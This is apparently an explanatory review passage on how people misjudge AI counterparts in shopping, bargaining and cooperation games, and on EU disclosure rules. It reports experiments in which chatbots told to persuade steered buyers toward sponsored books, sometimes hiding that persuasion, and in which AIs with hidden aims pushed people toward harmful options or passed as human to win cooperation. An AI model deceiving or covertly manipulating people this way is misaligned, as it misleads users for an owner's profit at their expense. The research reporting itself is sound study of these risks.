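A shopper can misjudge an AI's goal as well as how it will play. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One in five of the books, chosen at random, was "sponsored".

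Among people who used a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The rate was 26.8% with a chatbot that also listed them first but described every book neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, and only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added, the rate was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

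People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Someone who thought the chatbot was impartial would naturally read a caveat as a reason to avoid a book.

The sponsor clearly gains from this, but whether the shopper loses is less clear. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 in exchange for their book, about a third kept the book, and that share didn't differ significantly between groups. After people learned about the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The book was free, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could also make people pay too much.

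Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested harmful advice in hypothetical situations. Their 233 participants rated four options, three of them harmful, before and after talking to an AI. In the financial scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases when the AI had a hidden aim. The paper gives two figures for a neutral AI, 28% and 36%. Giving the AI a list of manipulation tactics made no clear difference, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to build such a system.

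### Competition, refusal and repeat business

Competition helps a misled buyer only if the rival's price is low enough. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 100 can buy it from a rival at a fixed price q if the AI refuses their offer. They would then pay the AI at most q, so their best offer is (q + L)/2.

| Price elsewhere | Offer if the buyer thinks the minimum starts at 60 | Offer if they think it starts at 80 | AI's gain from the false belief |
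|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| 75 | 67.5 | None, buys elsewhere | −7.5 |

A rival price of 90 saves the buyer 5 whatever they believe, but the AI still gains 10 from the exaggeration. If the rival charges 75, the exaggeration leads the buyer to choose the rival, and the AI loses a sale it would otherwise have made.

In three-player bargaining, people can protect themselves from a player who demands too much by choosing another partner. In a study by Godazgar and colleagues, players who faced one "human" and one "AI" and made a two-player deal kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "human" partner, a difference that wasn't clearly significant. Every "AI" was really a person, so the study shows how partner choice works but not whether it would stop an AI trained to exploit people.

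Refusing an offer can work even without a rival. If the buyer offers 80, the AI can accept and earn 20 above its minimum, or refuse in the hope of getting 90 and earning 30. Refusing pays only if the buyer is more than two-thirds likely to raise the offer to 90, so buyers who walk away more than a third of the time make the bluff unprofitable, even if none of them know the true minimum.

A seller who wants repeat business has another reason to hold back, because a customer who notices the steering may not return. Salvi and colleagues also told some chatbots to hide their attempts to persuade. These chatbots sold fewer sponsored books, but fewer people noticed the bias. The table shows estimated sales of sponsored books per customer over time for each approach, assuming that the sales and detection rates stay the same on every visit and that everyone who notices the bias leaves for good.

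| What the chatbot does | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Sales if nobody else leaves | Sales if 20% also leave after each visit for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | About 10% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Persuades without hiding it | 61.2% | 22.3% | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If customers leave only because they notice that the seller is steering them, the seller gains almost nothing from persuasion in the long run. If many would leave anyway, the seller has less future business to protect and earns the most by persuading them without hiding it. Persuasion is even more profitable if some customers notice it but stay.

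Repeated play can also help the AI. The profit-seeking trustee needed several rounds to build trust before it could exploit that trust, so people would have been safer from this tactic in a single round.

### Whether deployed systems exploit people

These experiments show that an AI can steer people when someone trains or instructs it to. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary AI negotiators look for people's weaknesses and profit from them.

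LLMs can be told what the other side wants and still fail to use this to their advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale covering ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. They scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, buyers' average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and sellers' fell from 0.45 to 0.40.

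The drop for sellers is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped them. Sellers worked out what the buyer wanted, then tended to offer it without getting enough in return. For example, those who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

Further training may change this. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that LLM sellers concede readily because their training rewards politeness and cooperation, and uses reinforcement learning to make them better at finding the buyers who will pay most. A company that sells through an AI has an obvious reason to train it this way. Facebook Marketplace already offers tools that help sellers handle price enquiries from several buyers and draft offers, though these tools don't necessarily exploit anyone.

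Higher profits wouldn't prove that an AI had exploited people, because it can also profit from miscalculations it did nothing to cause. The LLM suppliers may have profited from human retailers' miscalculations in this way.

The best evidence from everyday use comes from *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), which combined records of people's conversations with AI assistants and their later browsing and searches. It found that assistants can move people towards the brands they name, even people who had shown no previous interest in those brands. This influence is not necessarily exploitation, because a useful recommendation would have the same effect. To show exploitation, researchers would also need to know whether the assistant favoured brands that paid its owner, and whether people ended up with worse or more expensive products as a result.

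## Whether disclosure and experience correct the errors

A company that profits when people misjudge its AI has little reason to correct them. The law could require the company to tell people what they are dealing with, or people could learn this from repeated experience with the AI. Each remedy has corrected the errors in some experiments but not in others.

### Cooperation with hidden and disclosed bots

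In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested how much worse a cooperative bot does when people are told it is a bot. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. About half had a human partner and the rest had a bot. Within each group, about half were told the truth about whether their partner was human or a bot, and the others were told the opposite. This design separates the effect of what people are told from the effect of who they actually play with, but it requires deceiving some of them.

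The bot ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with other people. Calling the partner a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If that gap was the same for both kinds of partner, the four groups cooperated at roughly these rates:

| | Described as a human | Described as a bot |
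|---|---|---|
| Partner was a human | 46% | 36% |
| Partner was a bot | 51% | 41% |

The bot therefore did better than a human only while participants believed it was human. By the end of the game, people cooperated with the openly labelled bot as much as with each other, but this was because cooperation between people had declined, not because participants had become friendlier towards the bot.

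The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second, the odds of cooperating were about 60% higher when participants thought their partner was human, even after accounting for the partner's first move. People seem to have responded differently to the same behaviour depending on who they thought was behind it.

Their distrust may also have been partly self-fulfilling. S++ estimates its future payoff and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. The estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot.

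Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 other participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. The message had no effect. This result doesn't rule out mistaken beliefs about the bot, because the message didn't explain how the bot responds to defection, and someone who would exploit a human could follow the advice and still exploit the bot.

The penalty also appears with newer kinds of AI. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people cooperated about six percentage points more with AI agents labelled "human" than with those labelled as LLMs or as rule-based AI. The two AI labels had almost the same effect, so describing the technology more specifically didn't reduce the penalty.

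But the penalty can be avoided. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents in an experiment with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises, got as much cooperation as humans did. People who could chat with GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos also showed no penalty. About 40% of those who chatted before every round played as if they would cooperate whatever the model did, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. These shares are rough because so few players defected that the strategies are hard to tell apart.

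### Who gains when an AI hides

If people cooperate less when they know their partner is an AI, hiding that fact can raise the two sides' joint earnings. With the payoffs from Thielmann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates instead of defecting always earns 2 points less and gives the other player 4 points more. If disclosure lowers a person's cooperation rate by ten percentage points, that person makes five fewer cooperative moves over 50 rounds. If the bot's moves stay the same, the person gains 10 points, the bot loses 20, and their total falls by 10.

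In this example, the disguise benefits only the bot's owner and leaves the person worse off. The person would gain only if the bot responded to every two extra cooperative moves with more than one of its own. S++ may well have done so, since participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). However, that correlation may partly reflect people cooperating more when their partner is already cooperating.

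Passing as human works just as well for an AI that doesn't repay cooperation, and the company behind a profit-seeking trustee would also like people to think the trustee was human. Someone who gives up money out of kindness to a supposed person may be giving it to nobody, or to a company they wouldn't have chosen to help.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may conceal what they are. A bot can't ask permission at the start of a conversation without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare such a policy to orchestras' practice of auditioning musicians behind a screen to prevent discrimination. They acknowledge that blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as more efficient, while concealing that a bot is a bot may conflict with respect for the people it deals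 with.

In Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum suggests letting people find out afterwards whether they dealt with a bot. This would preserve cooperation in a first encounter and still let people learn from it, but it would come too late for anyone who had accepted a bad deal. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped people would have a right to know in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

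According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few undercover bots that always cooperate can make the people around them more cooperative, while groups with identifiable bots do no better than groups of humans. But people who see many cooperators also become more likely to exploit them.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *One Month to Go* (2026), lists two exceptions: where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and where the law authorises the system for law enforcement.

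The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers every risk category, according to the law firm Goodwin's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now in Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give practical advice on complying. According to DLA Piper (2026), the guidelines aren't binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and AI agents are among the systems covered.

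Ferraz and Houf point out that the Act leaves open what else people should learn about the AI. In their all-pay auction, the wording of the AI's description changed how people bid, so a company might choose whichever true description earns it the most.

Knowing only that a counterpart is an AI does little to help people predict its behavior. Other facts would prevent more of their mistakes.

| What a company could disclose | Mistake it could prevent |
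|---|---|
| Who receives the AI's earnings | Treating someone's delegate badly in the belief that nobody loses |
| What goal the company gave it | Taking a sales pitch for impartial advice |
| Whether it remembers past deals | Refusing an offer to teach a lesson to an AI that will forget it |
| Which version is running, and when it changed | Relying on experience with an older version |

Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply to someone who privately asks a chatbot what to offer and types in the answer, because the chatbot never deals directly with the other side. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, hiding an AI's help in this way spared people the other side's negative reaction.

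### Learning to choose an AI partner

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 975 people in the UK and the US, that tested whether people can learn which partners to trust. Some participants were selectors and others were candidates. In each round, a selector received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could ask both the same question, read their answers, and then either invest the 10 points in one candidate or keep them. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how much to return.

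Both candidates decided how much they would return before they knew whether the selector had chosen them. At the end of the round, the selector saw both amounts, including the rejected candidate's. Selectors met a different pair each time, so they could learn about bots and humans in general but couldn't build a relationship with anyone.

In most groups, five of the ten candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots had no instructions about strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. In the first experiment, bots returned 19 points on average and humans returned 11.

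When nobody knew which candidates were bots, selectors chose a human in 45% of rounds and a bot in 41%. Selectors could have told the two apart by length, because the bots' messages were about two and a half times as long. A selector who always invested in whoever wrote more would have picked the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, but selectors did so in only 57%. They expected 14 points from bots, which was 5 too low, and 13 from humans, which was slightly too high.

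In the second experiment, half of the groups saw an icon that identified each candidate as a bot or a human. The icons hurt the bots at first and helped them later.

| With icons | First two rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in a bot | 36% | 54% |
| Invested in a human | 53% | 39% |
| Kept the points | 11% | 7% |

Mistaken beliefs can't explain why selectors avoided bots at the start. In the first two rounds, they expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, so by their own estimates they were giving up money to invest in a human. They may have wanted a person to have the rest of the 30 points. Avoiding bots cost them more than they realised, because bots returned about 7 points more than humans. By the last round, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. Experience had brought their estimate of the difference closer to the actual one, though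 it may not have made them like bots any better.

Even then, the preference for bots was moderate. If two of the ten candidates are drawn at random, at least one is a bot 78% of the time. Choosing a bot in 54% of all rounds therefore means choosing one in about 70% of the rounds where a bot was available.

In the second experiment in Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, selectors' mistakes left them an average of 3.9 points short of the best possible payoff without the icons and 2.7 points short with them.

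The third experiment lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, and the icons had the same two effects. In the second half, selectors without icons came to choose bots more often than humans (50% to 41%). These figures imply that they still invested about nine times out of ten, although Jiang and colleagues emphasise that these selectors increasingly kept their points.

Human candidates were at a disadvantage once icons let selectors identify the bots, but they didn't respond by returning more. In the 10-round games, they received fewer investments but earned as much as before because they returned less. In the 18-round games, their earnings fell in the second half. Without icons, humans had benefited because selectors gave them some of the credit for the bots' generosity.

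### What feedback a person needs

Participants in Jiang and colleagues' experiment overcame their bias against bots within ten rounds, while participants in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment kept theirs for 50 rounds. The experiments differed in several ways, and neither shows which difference mattered. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, selectors could compare bots and humans side by side, and the bots behaved the same way however people treated them. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each person had one partner, and the bot adjusted its play to theirs. A bot that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma can also be exploited, so people might recognise that it is cooperative and still defect.

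To correct a wrong belief, a person has to know which kind of counterpart produced each result. A simple learning rule shows why:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (amount returned − old expectation)

where α sets how much the latest result counts. Jiang and colleagues used a model of this type that also let a result from a bot change what selectors expected of humans, and the reverse. Suppose α is 0.3, a selector starts by expecting 12 points from everyone, bots return 19 and humans return 11. If the selector can tell them apart, ten results from bots raise the expectation for bots to 18.8. If not, the selector has a single expectation that hovers around 15 for everyone. The selector then has no reason to prefer bots and earns about 15 per investment instead of 19.

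People also need to see what would have happened if they had chosen differently, because the results of their own choices correct too much trust more reliably than too little. A selector who expected 19 points from a bot that returned 8 would discover the mistake after one investment. A selector who expected bots to return only 8 would keep the 10 points instead of investing, and would never discover the mistake without seeing what the rejected candidates would have returned.

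Experience can't help someone who plays only once. A person who sells a house to an AI buyer may never deal with one again, and if the AI accepts, the seller learns only that the price was within its limit. Records of what the AI had accepted from other people would help more. Fu and colleagues' repeated tests of GPT-5.4 revealed far more about its limits than any participant could learn in ten rounds.

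Experience with a bot can mislead people once the bot is updated. Suppose a selector has learned to expect 19 points from a bot, and a new version returns only 8. With α at 0.3, the expectation stays above 10 until the selector has invested five more times, losing 2 points each time. If the company updates the bot that often, the selector's expectation may never catch up. First movers in Osaka could learn to earn more from GPT-5.4 partly because its play stayed the same.

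A label that groups all AI together creates a similar problem. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who saw one chatbot behave immorally thought worse of chatbots in general. When the wrongdoer had a name, people still generalised from one AI to others but no longer from one human to others. Someone cheated by one company's AI may therefore distrust an honest AI from another company.

Repetition alone may not correct these errors either. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants spent 50 rounds describing and identifying images with the same partner, without knowing whether it was a person or GPT-5. Pairs of people developed shared conventions, as did pairs of AIs, but mixed pairs did not. In the three-player bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the gap between players labelled "human" and "AI" hadn't clearly shrunk after ten rounds.

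### Whether habits carry over to people

People who get used to a compliant AI might start to expect compliance from other people. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this "norm leakage". They propose that users learn to give chatbots blunt orders because politeness makes little difference, and then bring this habit to conversations with people. They also suggest that flattering, agreeable chatbots make norm leakage worse. This is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that some people may instead practise patience with an AI or keep the two kinds of conversation separate.

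The closest experimental evidence comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024). As Gu and colleagues describe it, 1,261 people talked to GPT-4, which the researchers presented either as an AI or as a person called Alex. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used more demanding language and later judged a stranger's work more harshly. The difference in harshness was small, at 0.24 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the AI group would judge more harshly than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

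Gu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Harrell and Traeger, in which 4,171 people made more than 83,000 decisions in economic games. People who had met bots that defected cooperated less with humans afterwards. This is good evidence that behaviour can carry over from bots to humans, but it doesn't show that a compliant AI would have the same effect. A four-week study found that heavier users of a chatbot socialised less with people, but it had no comparison group without AI, so lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

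Kim and McGill found that people rated other people as less human after encountering machines with social and emotional abilities. PsyPost reports that the effect reversed when a robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, perhaps because people then saw it as too different to compare with themselves.

None of these experiments tested whether someone who has bargained with an easy-going AI drives a harder bargain with a person, but Jiang and colleagues measured how contact with generous bots changes what people expect to earn from humans. In their first experiment, where selectors didn't know that some candidates were bots, expectations of humans were roughly accurate in the first round. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points from humans, who returned only 9.7. Anyone who invested in a human because of that belief got back slightly less, on average, than the 10 points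 they started with.
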